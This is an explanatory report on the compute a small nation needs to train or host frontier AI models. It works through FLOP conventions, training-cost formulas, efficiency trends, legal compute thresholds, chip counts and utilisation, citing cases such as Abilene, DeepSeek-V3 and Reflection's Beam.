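# The computing power a small nation needs to train or run frontier AI models

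## Units, terms and what counts as a frontier model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. American and Chinese companies make the leading ones, and a growing number of governments want "sovereign AI", meaning systems that their own institutions can build, or at least keep running, without another country's permission. For a state with limited funds, the main obstacle is computing power. A developer needs many thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to run them, and a few firms in a few countries supply both the chips and the finished models. How much computing power a country needs depends mainly on whether it wants to train its own model or run one that someone else has trained.

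### Quantity and speed

Training or running a model consists of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, which are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Building a model takes a certain quantity of these operations, and a machine's speed is the number it performs per second, written FLOPS. A zettaFLOP is therefore 10^21 operations, and a zettaFLOPS is 10^21 operations per second. For smaller amounts the prefixes are peta (10^15) and exa (10^18). News reports often write "FLOPs" with a small s, which is the plural of FLOP and refers to a quantity. *AI Sovereignty and National Power*, a system-dynamics study that measures national AI power in zettaFLOPS, treats the quantity as a stock and the speed as a flow.

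A machine that delivers one zettaFLOPS finishes 10^26 operations, or 100,000 zettaFLOP, in 100,000 seconds, which is about 28 hours. A machine a hundred times slower could do the same job in 116 days. A poorer country can therefore make up for a smaller machine, up to a point, by running it for longer.

### Models, weights and chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. A training run is the computation that sets the parameters. Kaplan (2026) describes its two main stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict, and so to compress, enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as a helpful assistant. Inference is using the trained model to answer requests, and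 "hosting" a model means running inference on machines inside the country.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic the model does per token, while the total number determines how much memory it occupies.

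A model's parameters are stored in a file called the weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls a model open-weight if its developer has released the weights for anyone to download and run, and reserves "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. With the weights alone, a government can run and adapt a model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

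AI chips are processors specialised for multiplying large tables of numbers. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), nearly all from the American company Nvidia, though Google and others design their own. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip announced in 2022) that would have the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, although the H100 itself by then brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue.

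### Why a speed needs a number format

An H100 chip's speed depends on the format in which it stores numbers. It can use 16 bits (binary digits) or 8 for each number, among other formats. Halving the bits halves the storage and doubles the speed, according to NVIDIA (2022), but makes the numbers less precise. One of the chip's two 8-bit formats uses one bit for the sign, four for the scale and only three for the digits. A mode called "sparsity", which skips zeros, can double the speed again, but only for models whose parameters contain zeros in a fixed, regular pattern, which trained models normally lack. Speed without sparsity is called "dense" speed.

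Nvidia's launch table listed the H100 at 4 petaFLOPS for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, 2 for dense 8-bit and 1 for dense 16-bit. The final specifications, listed in Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, are about one per cent lower. These are all peak speeds, and a real job achieves less because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a job achieves.

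One example is the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, a data centre whose chips Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. The research group Epoch AI estimated its capacity in early 2026 at 254,674 H100-equivalents. The following figures are for the same buildings.

| Convention | One H100 (petaFLOPS) | Abilene, early 2026 (zettaFLOPS) | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit with sparsity, peak | 4 | 1.02 | 27 hours |
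| Dense 8-bit, peak | 2 | 0.51 | 2.3 days |
| Dense 16-bit, peak | 1 | 0.25 | 4.5 days |
| Dense 16-bit at 40% utilisation | 0.4 | 0.10 | 11 days |

*AI Sovereignty and National Power* takes the top row as the site's capacity, before any discount for uptime or memory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts a site's chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their combined 8-bit speed by 1.979 petaFLOPS, the H100's dense figure, because training does not benefit from sparsity. Multiplying the result by 4 petaFLOPS, the H100's speed with sparsity, doubles it. The six digits of 254,674 also suggest more precision than the estimate has, because Epoch AI's six sources for the power capacity of each building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts.

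Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 all eight buildings were operating and the site had reached 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2 zettaFLOPS in dense 8-bit and 1 in dense 16-bit. "One zettaFLOPS" therefore describes Abilene at the start of the year by the most generous convention and in November by the strictest, and a reader who compared the two figures without checking the conventions would miss a fourfold expansion.

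The range is wider on newer hardware. For a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, NVIDIA advertises 2 zettaFLOPS for inference in a 4-bit format, 0.7 for training in 8-bit and 0.16 in 16-bit, so the highest figure is more than twelve times the lowest. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit increases speed more than fourfold on Rubin, compared with twofold on the H100. This makes the H100-equivalent a less consistent unit, since one Rubin counts as nearly nine H100s by 8-bit speed but four by 16-bit speed.

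Some announcements don't state the number format. Oracle (2025) promised "16 zettaFLOPS of peak performance" from a cluster design of up to 800,000 Nvidia chips, the design in use at Abilene. TechRadar's *Oracle claims to have the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud* calculated this as 20 petaFLOPS per chip and matched that figure to Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI's figures for the first building at Abilene, 127,000 H100-equivalents from roughly 50,000 chips, imply about 2.5 petaFLOPS per chip at dense 16-bit precision. At that rate, 800,000 chips would deliver 2 zettaFLOPS, an eighth of the advertised figure. A finance ministry comparing suppliers' offers could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in value.

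From here on, speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic, at 1 petaFLOPS per H100, unless the text names another format. This is a cautious choice, because Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use dense 8-bit numbers, and a team that can do the same may need as few as half the H100s. But keeping 8-bit training stable takes more skill, which a first-time developer should not assume it has. The 16-bit format is also a fairer basis for comparison with older models.

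### What "frontier" means, and why it moves

Lawmakers have mostly defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies the term "frontier model" to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10,000 zettaFLOP.

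A fixed compute threshold is easy to write into a statute, but it gradually stops matching the frontier. As computing power grows, more models exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, far too many for all of them to be at the frontier. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the frontier with less compute than the threshold. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Defining frontier models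 by operations would thus exclude some of the models that a government wants.

"Frontier" therefore refers here to capability. Measuring capability is harder than counting operations because developers keep replacing tests that have become too easy, and scores on different tests are not comparable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a statistical method for combining many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index of this kind has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Developers also track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text, but Kaplan points out that it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which gives a model much of its practical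 skill.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index he used with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimates the usual lag at about four months. Raschka acknowledges that the true lag may be longer, because laboratories can have stronger models that they have not released. Even so, a country that trains nothing can download a model that would have been at the public frontier about three months earlier, and any national training project has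 to be judged against that alternative.

The hardware is advancing as fast as the scores. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated from 16-bit speeds that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site near Atlanta could have completed 23 runs of that size every month. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, the largest site would become about 35 times bigger in the three years a government might take to plan, finance and build a data centre.

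### The reference run

Because the frontier keeps moving, this report uses a fixed reference run of 10^26 training operations, or 100,000 zettaFLOP, completed in 100 days. That total matches California's legal threshold and exceeds what most of the Claude models of 2026 needed, and the duration is close to GPT-4's. The run requires 1,000 zettaFLOP a day, so it needs a machine that actually delivers 0.0116 zettaFLOPS around the clock, roughly a ninth of what Abilene could have delivered in early 2026 at 40% utilisation. Completing such a run does not guarantee a frontier model. Anthropic considers its training more efficient than that of its competitors, and a newcomer who used the same number of operations with weaker methods and data would get a weaker model.

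Training takes a fixed amount of computation, after which the machine is free for other work, but running a model, or inference, takes a rate of computation that the country must sustain for as long as people use the model. That rate rises with the number of users and the length of the answers. Inference can start with far less hardware, though. Stored at 8 bits per parameter, Ergo's weights fill about 1.1 terabytes, and fourteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, are enough to hold them. The reference training run would occupy tens of thousands of these chips together for more than three months. A state can begin hosting with one small cluster and add more as demand grows, whereas most of a training machine has to be in place before the run starts.

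## How many operations it takes to train a frontier model

The reference run of 100,000 zettaFLOP is a round number, and a government planning a particular model needs a way to work out its own. Two quantities settle most of the total: the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and the number of tokens in the training text. The usual estimate multiplies the two together and then by six:

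C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens.

### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a list of numbers, which represents a token, by tables of parameters. For each token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which adds the product to a running sum. Passing a token through the model therefore takes 2 operations per active parameter, and inference requires only this pass.

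Training continues with a backward pass. The software compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, then works back through the tables to find how each number contributed to the error. At every table it calculates the effect of the numbers that entered the table, which it needs to continue to the layer before, and the effect of the parameters, which it uses to adjust them. Each of these two calculations takes about as many multiplications and additions as the forward pass did, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per parameter and the whole cycle takes 6.

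The Chinese company DeepSeek published both quantities for DeepSeek-V3, a model of December 2024 and so by now a historical example. It has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3,300 zettaFLOP

That is a thirtieth of the reference run. The reduction comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Using all of them on the same text would have taken about 60,000 zettaFLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a few months earlier, uses all its parameters for every token, and Epoch AI estimates that training it on a similar quantity of text took 38,000 zettaFLOP.

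Moonshot's Kimi K2, a 2025 forerunner of today's leading open-weight model, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3,000 zettaFLOP. Training a late-2026 model such as Amazon's Ergo, with 55 billion active parameters, takes 330 zettaFLOP per trillion tokens of text. Training it on as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on would take 4,900 zettaFLOP, and training it on twice as much would take about 9,800.

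By the same formula, 100,000 zettaFLOP could train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens of text. A model of Ergo's size would need 300 trillion tokens to use the same number of operations. For any given number of operations, some balance between parameters and text produces the lowest pretraining loss. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier developers train on up to 100 times more text than that optimum would suggest, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. A state that expects to serve a whole population has the same reason to train a small model on more text, provided it can find enough.

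### What the formula leaves out

Some of the formula's omissions are small. It leaves out the arithmetic that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which is significant only for long passages. It also leaves out work that developers have to repeat after a fault, and the experiments before the main run. Reinforcement learning is a much larger omission.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing an attempt takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token, and training on it takes another 6. The total is about 8, compared with 6 in pretraining. An attempt that the developer discards takes only 2. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size would have to produce and train on about 11 trillion tokens of attempts before this stage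 required as many operations as its pretraining.

In 2024 developers could almost ignore the computing needed after pretraining. By DeepSeek's own account, the final stage of V3's training, which included reinforcement learning, took about 0.2 per cent of the chip time. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written in 2025, reported that the cost of this later training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. For a 2026 model, doubling the formula's answer is a reasonable but rough allowance for the later training.

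Developers use reinforcement learning because it adds a great deal of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were almost the same. They scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, also gives figures for GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A country that budgeted for pretraining alone would get a model closer to GPT-4.5, which has a lot of knowledge but is comparatively poor at applying it.

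### How much closed models have used

Developers of closed models rarely publish their parameter counts or the size of their training text, so outsiders have to estimate the number of operations. Epoch AI grades its estimates by the quality of the evidence. The most reliable are based on published model sizes, or on which chips a company used and for how long. Epoch AI used this approach to estimate 460,000 zettaFLOP for Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, and later estimated about 500,000 for Grok 4. Other estimates are based on what companies say about training costs. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 11,000 to 100,000 zettaFLOP.

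Where even such hints are missing, Epoch AI estimates the number of operations from a model's test scores, using the usual relationship between the two. It checked this method on models whose true figures it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error among the named examples was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1,000 zettaFLOP to train but was estimated at 4,600. Such overestimates are to be expected when a developer gets better scores out of each operation than its rivals do.

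According to McCandlish, outsiders have been overestimating the computation used to train Anthropic's models too. On 4 December 2026, he disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 100,000 zettaFLOP, and many considerably less. He later confirmed that the total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by the forum user backslashN. IT之家 reports that he acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since laboratories normally keep it secret, but he thought the subject had become too important for secrecy.

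Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, pointed out in reply to backslashN that the statement about "most" models would still be true if Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded 100,000 zettaFLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did as well, and that the models below that figure likely include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model on public sale, may therefore have taken more operations to train than the reference run. Nesov guesses that its predecessor, Fable 5.0, took 300,000 zettaFLOP.

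Nesov also revised his own estimate for the Opus 4 models. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives roughly 300,000 zettaFLOP by the formula. After the disclosure he suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 73,000 zettaFLOP. Both estimates are guesses, but the fourfold difference fairly indicates how far off a careful outsider can be.

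A company's statement about its own training runs is better evidence than an inference from test scores. However, this statement gives only an upper limit for most of one company's models, without naming them, and that company believes it is more efficient than its competitors. xAI's experience suggests that a company with weaker methods gets less from its training data. Transformer reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University attributed this to an attempt at brute force: "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." So 100,000 zettaFLOP looks sufficient for one of the world's best teams to train a model at or near the frontier. A national laboratory making its first attempt should expect to need several times as much for the same result, if it can achieve it at all.

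The count for a single run can also leave out operations performed elsewhere. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the outputs of the larger Mythos 5, a technique called distillation. If he is right, Opus 4.8's total omits the operations that went into Mythos 5, even though they contributed to it. A newcomer has no larger model of its own to learn from, so it would have to train one or rely on someone else's. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10^26 operations, but he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. Anthropic's spending on computing supports his view. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

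### The same capability gets cheaper while the largest runs grow

Better training methods and better data let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how quickly this happens. The researchers first looked at families of Meta's Llama models in which only the scale of training differed, and measured how much capability rose with additional operations. They then took the frontier models of successive years and asked how much of the improvement remained once they had allowed for the growth in operations. The remainder, 0.297 units a year on their capability scale, is the contribution of better methods. Dividing it by the slope from the Llama families, 0.168, and taking the exponential gives the annual saving:

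e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

On this estimate, the number of operations needed to reach the same level falls to about a sixth each year. The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the slope comes from three families of four models each. Two families imply yearly reductions of fourfold and fivefold, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold. A second calculation, which follows the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, gives a ninefold yearly reduction.

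A small state may see less of this saving than a leading laboratory. Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the operations needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut them by a factor of 3.7. Since the two gains were largely independent, they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. The experiment covered only pretraining, at no more than 0.01 zettaFLOP per run, so its result is not directly comparable with the sixfold estimate. But it measures what someone outside the laboratories could have gained from public knowledge.

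The small scale may account for part of the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements do little or nothing in small runs and become valuable only in large ones. In his invented example, the mixture-of-experts design saves about a tenth of the compute at 0.1 zettaFLOP and three quarters at 10,000 zettaFLOP. If real methods behave like this, a developer with a modest budget benefits less from the same published technique than a developer with a large one.

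Suppose that a model at today's frontier takes 100,000 zettaFLOP. The number of operations needed to reach the same level later depends heavily on which rate applies:

| Annual saving | Basis | After one year (zettaFLOP) | After two years (zettaFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Public methods in small runs, from Patel and Han | 53,000 | 28,000 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 17,000 | 2,800 |
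| 9-fold | Most efficient models, same study | 11,000 | 1,200 |

At the central rate, a country that waited two years could match today's frontier with fewer operations than DeepSeek-V3 took. Waiting makes sense if the country wants a model for a fixed purpose, such as translating official documents, but the frontier would move in the meantime. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. At that pace, the country would be two such steps behind the frontier when it finished.

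The country could instead spend the full 100,000 zettaFLOP on a new model every year. Better methods alone would improve its models by about 0.3 units a year, if it learned of every improvement as soon as the leaders did. The frontier would still advance 0.25 units a year faster, and after two years the gap would have grown by about eleven months of frontier progress. To keep pace, the country would have to multiply its operations by about 4.5 every year, from 100,000 zettaFLOP to about 2 million after two years. This is close to the historical growth of the largest runs, which Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts at 4.6-fold a year.

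The largest runs have probably grown more slowly than that since early 2025. If the trend had continued from Grok-3, they would approach 10 million zettaFLOP in early 2027. Transformer reported that GPT-5 used less pretraining than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI did not have enough chips free for a much larger run and could get more from reinforcement learning. Josh You of Epoch AI did not expect anyone to pretrain a model with a million zettaFLOP before 2027. Anthropic has postponed its next large pretraining run to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 million zettaFLOP, less than a sixth of the amount the trend implies.

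Slower growth in the largest runs doesn't necessarily help followers. If the frontier kept advancing in 2026 while many of the leading models stayed below 100,000 zettaFLOP, then better methods accounted for more of the progress, and the best of those methods are private. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss, measured on a fixed sample of its own code, has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. Larger runs and better methods both lower the loss, so the curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Capability scores have not accelerated as much, according to 机器之心. Still, the sixfold estimate is based on models released before 2026 and may already be too low for the leading companies. Lorica notes that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of further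 breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work.

A small state can buy operations, at least in principle, but it can't buy unpublished methods in the same way. It has to hire people who know them, rediscover them through experiments or wait for a laboratory to publish them. With each month of delay, it loses some of the saving assumed in the table.

### Legal thresholds on the same scale

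The computing used to train known models can be compared with two legal thresholds, California's 100,000 zettaFLOP and the European Union's 10,000 zettaFLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model above the European threshold poses "systemic risks". New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure as California, 机器之心 reports.

| Model or threshold | ZettaFLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3,000 | Formula, pretraining only |
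| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3,300 | Formula, pretraining only |
| EU AI Act; Anthropic's proposal | 10,000 | Threshold |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 21,000 | Epoch AI, from chips and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 38,000 | Epoch AI, from published figures |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 64,000 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | 100,000 | Threshold |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 150,000 | Epoch AI, speculative |
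| Grok-3 (2025) | 460,000 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 500,000 | Epoch AI |

A model's rank in the table is a poor guide to its quality. GPT-4 ranks well above DeepSeek-V3, although V3 is newer and better. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is also less certain than its place in the table suggests. Epoch AI considered anything from 50,000 to 200,000 zettaFLOP plausible, and McCandlish's remarks about overestimates suggest the lower part of that range is more likely.

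A developer can calculate before training whether its model will cross a threshold. A model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, would reach the European limit after pretraining on 45 trillion tokens and the Californian limit after 450 trillion. A national project on the scale of the Chinese open-weight models of 2024 and 2025 would stay below both. The reference run would use ten times the European limit, and any extra reinforcement learning would take it over the Californian one.

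McCandlish's disclosure was partly an argument about where to set these limits. IT之家 reports that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point before it proposed 10^25. McCandlish argued that the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, the main public repository of AI models, outside the rules. He expects the 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because a company with efficient methods has more strong models between the two thresholds.

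Lowering the threshold helps regulators only for a limited time. If the operations needed for a given capability fall sixfold a year, a model equal to one that takes 10^26 today will take less than 10^25 in about fifteen months. At the slower rate implied by Patel and Han's experiments, the same change would take more than three and a half years. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of the training run. backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would restrain AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since a cluster too small to attract attention may soon be large enough to train a dangerous model. A small state with a small cluster would benefit from the same trend if it could obtain the methods.

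## The machine: chips, days and electricity

To turn a count of operations into a number of chips, a planner has to decide how long the run may last and estimate how much work each chip will do in that time:

chips = operations ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds)

The reference run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and completes 40 per cent of that at the utilisation assumed so far:

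10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 H100s

These chips have a combined peak speed of 0.029 zettaFLOPS, of which they deliver 0.0116. The table applies the same assumptions to runs of other sizes. Its last column gives the number of chips needed to finish each run in nine months (270 days).

| Run (zettaFLOP) | Comparable to | Speed delivered (zettaFLOPS) | Peak speed (zettaFLOPS) | H100s, 100 days | H100s, nine months |
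|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 950 | 350 |
| 10,000 | EU threshold | 0.0012 | 0.003 | 2,900 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | Reference run | 0.0116 | 0.029 | 29,000 | 11,000 |
| 500,000 | Grok 4 | 0.058 | 0.145 | 145,000 | 54,000 |

None of these runs needs a machine of one zettaFLOPS. Such a machine would have about a million H100s, roughly the present size of Abilene, and would finish the reference run in three days. Even a run the size of Grok 4's would use only a seventh of it for 100 days. The largest companies build on that scale because they train many models and serve hundreds of millions of users. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or nearly 50 reference runs, by the end of 2027.

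### What a chip delivers in practice

The 40 per cent is the weakest number in the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an engineering manual, gives it as the minimum to aim for, but results vary widely. In *MegaScale* (2024), ByteDance's engineers reached 55.2 per cent on 12,288 Nvidia chips of the generation before the H100, with a 175-billion-parameter model that used every parameter for every token. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports 32 per cent for a mixture-of-experts model with 352 billion parameters, falling to 28 per cent as the cluster grew.

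Mixture-of-experts models need fewer operations but use the chips less efficiently, because each token involves less arithmetic and more traffic between chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper by NVIDIA engineers, reports that large multiplications took about 70 per cent of the running time for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model and less than half for DeepSeek-V3. When the engineers trained a model of V3's design on 1,024 H100s, each chip averaged 0.368 petaFLOPS. That is 19 per cent of the chip's peak for the 8-bit numbers they used, or 37 per cent of its 16-bit peak. The table's assumption of 0.4 petaFLOPS per H100 is therefore slightly optimistic for this kind of model, even with tuning by the chip's manufacturer.

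In the same tests, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on the newer GB200 chip raised the measured training speed by only 22 per cent, from 0.857 to 1.048 petaFLOPS, although the peak speed doubles. The switch is therefore unlikely to halve the number of chips a team needs.

Reflection, an American start-up that has just trained its first large model, may be a better guide for a national laboratory than Nvidia or ByteDance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's machine in detail. Reflection pretrained Beam, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. That works out to 3,340 zettaFLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3. Reflection used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 2,000 chips would have been enough to do the work in the same time.

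The company lost the rest in two ways. Utilisation was 21 per cent when the run was going smoothly and 18 per cent on average. Only 77 per cent of the time went into training steps that the team kept, with the remainder lost to crashes, restarts, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. Overall, the chips delivered about 13 per cent of their peak speed. At that rate, the reference run would need the equivalent of 90,000 H100s instead of 29,000. Fixes that Reflection introduced for the last fifth of the run raised the share of productive time to 92 per cent, so some of the loss was avoidable. But a country's first team would probably have to learn similar lessons on its own machine.

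After pretraining, Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, which took more than twice as much chip time as pretraining. At least four fifths of the chips generated attempts at problems while the others trained on the results. Generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, so the chip time for this stage can grow much faster than the number of operations. A government that doubles the pretraining operations to allow for reinforcement learning may still reserve its machine for too short a time.

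### Why the chips have to sit together

A country can't assemble a training machine from chips scattered among its universities and ministries. A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so developers divide the model as well as the text among thousands of them. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) lists the traffic that each way of dividing the work creates:

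- If several chips share one multiplication, they have to exchange partial results constantly and with very little delay.
- If each group of chips holds different layers of the model, it passes its results to the next group and receives corrections on the way back.
- If each group works on different text, all the groups have to combine their corrections before the next step.
- If chips hold different experts, every token travels to the chips with its chosen experts and back again.

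The faster the network carries this traffic, the more of the chips' peak speed the developer gets. In Reflection's cluster, a chip could exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in its 72-chip rack, but only about 0.1 terabytes a second with chips in other racks. When experts are spread over several servers, exchanging tokens can take up to 60 per cent of training time if nobody optimises it, according to NVIDIA's engineers. On a 512-chip cluster, assigning servers to a job at random, regardless of where they are in the building, can make the job two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

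Some of the work can be split among computers that are far apart. Beam's reinforcement learning needed isolated computers where the model could try out programs, and Reflection spread these over more than 20 clusters in four regions. The largest developers may also divide a training run among several sites, but those sites are big clusters with fast links between them.

Because the chips work in step, a single failure can halt them all. Meta has reported an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for a job on 16,000, according to *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping such jobs running. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training, about 78 per cent of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Meta's engineers still kept the job productive more than 90 per cent of the time.

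Reflection had 103 recoveries in three weeks, and a typical one took about an hour, including the slow return to full speed. Its engineers used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the main job and kept the others as spares, which ran less urgent work until they were needed. At that ratio, a state that needs 29,000 working chips would need to install about 32,600. New machines are especially prone to faults. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, attributes some interruptions to starting training on a cluster that had not yet entered regular service.

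### Trading time for chips

The largest Salamandra model had 40 billion parameters, and its developers expected the training to take about 215 days. A state with few chips can always train for longer. Doubling the reference run to 200 days would halve the number of H100s needed to 14,500. But hardware and training methods keep improving, so a rival that starts later and finishes on the same day may get a better model for the same money.

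Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated when a longer run stops being worthwhile. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed date by which the model must be ready. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at time T gets

F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

operations per dollar, where H₀ is the value for money at the outset. Starting later increases the middle term, because the developer buys better chips, but shortens the time left to use them. The two effects balance when the run lasts exactly 1/g. Any longer run would have produced more if it had started later.

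Hardware alone improves slowly enough to justify runs of 3.6 years. Training methods improve much faster, and since a developer largely fixes the method at the start of a run, their rate of improvement adds to g. With more recent estimates of 1.35-fold a year for hardware and threefold for methods, Epoch AI gets

1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times at the frontier have grown by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around 2027.

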